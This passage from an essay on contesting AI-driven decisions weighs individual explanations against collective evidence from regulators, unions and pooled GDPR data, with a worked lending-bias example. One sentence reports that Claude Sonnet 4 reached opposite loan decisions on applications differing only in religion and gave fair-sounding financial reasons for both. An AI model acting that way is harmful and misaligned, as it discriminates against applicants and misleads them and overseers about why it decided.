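Consumer groups defend individual explanations as the starting point for any challenge. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who don't know why a company refused them cannot contest an unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decision, and that companies then escape scrutiny. An explanation at least shows that a system was involved and who used it, which many applicants in the Workday case cannot show.

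An explanation can also mislead. The list of reasons Earnest could give for refusing an applicant allegedly did not always include the real one. Claude Sonnet 4 made opposite decisions on two loan applications that differed only in the applicant's religion, and gave fair-sounding financial reasons for both.

Even an honest explanation may not help a person who suspects discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses 40 per cent of applicants from group A and 46 per cent of equally qualified applicants from group B, and bias accounts for the extra six points. Of every 46 people refused in group B, 40 would have been refused anyway. Each refused applicant in that group therefore has only a 13 per cent chance (6 in 46) of having lost the loan because of bias, and could not show that this was more likely than not. The group as a whole could prove the bias with records of 1,000 applicants from each group,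 because a gap of six points would arise by chance less than one time in 100.

A policy that explores makes individual explanations even less informative. In the earlier credit-limit example, the bank raised the limit 30 per cent of the time, so two customers with identical records could get different results. An accurate explanation to the one who lost out would be that she was partly unlucky. She would have a stronger complaint if the bank had given people like her only a 10 per cent chance, but she would need many customers' records to find that out.

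This favours giving access to regulators, unions and other bodies that can gather many cases. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office could examine the variables in Earnest's scoring model, which no rejected borrower had been able to do. Aloisi and De Stefano want unions to bargain over software before an employer introduces it, because workers who hear about it shortly before installation have no real influence. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality and kept the productivity gains. However, three firms are a small sample, and neither job quality nor productivity is a measure of discrimination.

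People can use their individual rights to gather some of the evidence for a collective challenge. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to obtain their own data and defend their rights at work. If enough drivers pool their data, they can compare pay or job offers without waiting for a regulator. The article also describes a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's original proposals to amend the GDPR would weaken workers' data rights. That would make both individual and collective challenges harder.

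But group evidence does not show who should get a remedy. In the example, the records prove that the lender wrongly refused about six of every 100 applicants from group B, but not which ones. If the lender first removed the bias, offering all 46 refused applicants a new assessment would reach those six. To identify them directly, an investigator would have to rerun altered copies of all 46 applications, which is impossible if nobody saved the version of the policy that made the decisions.
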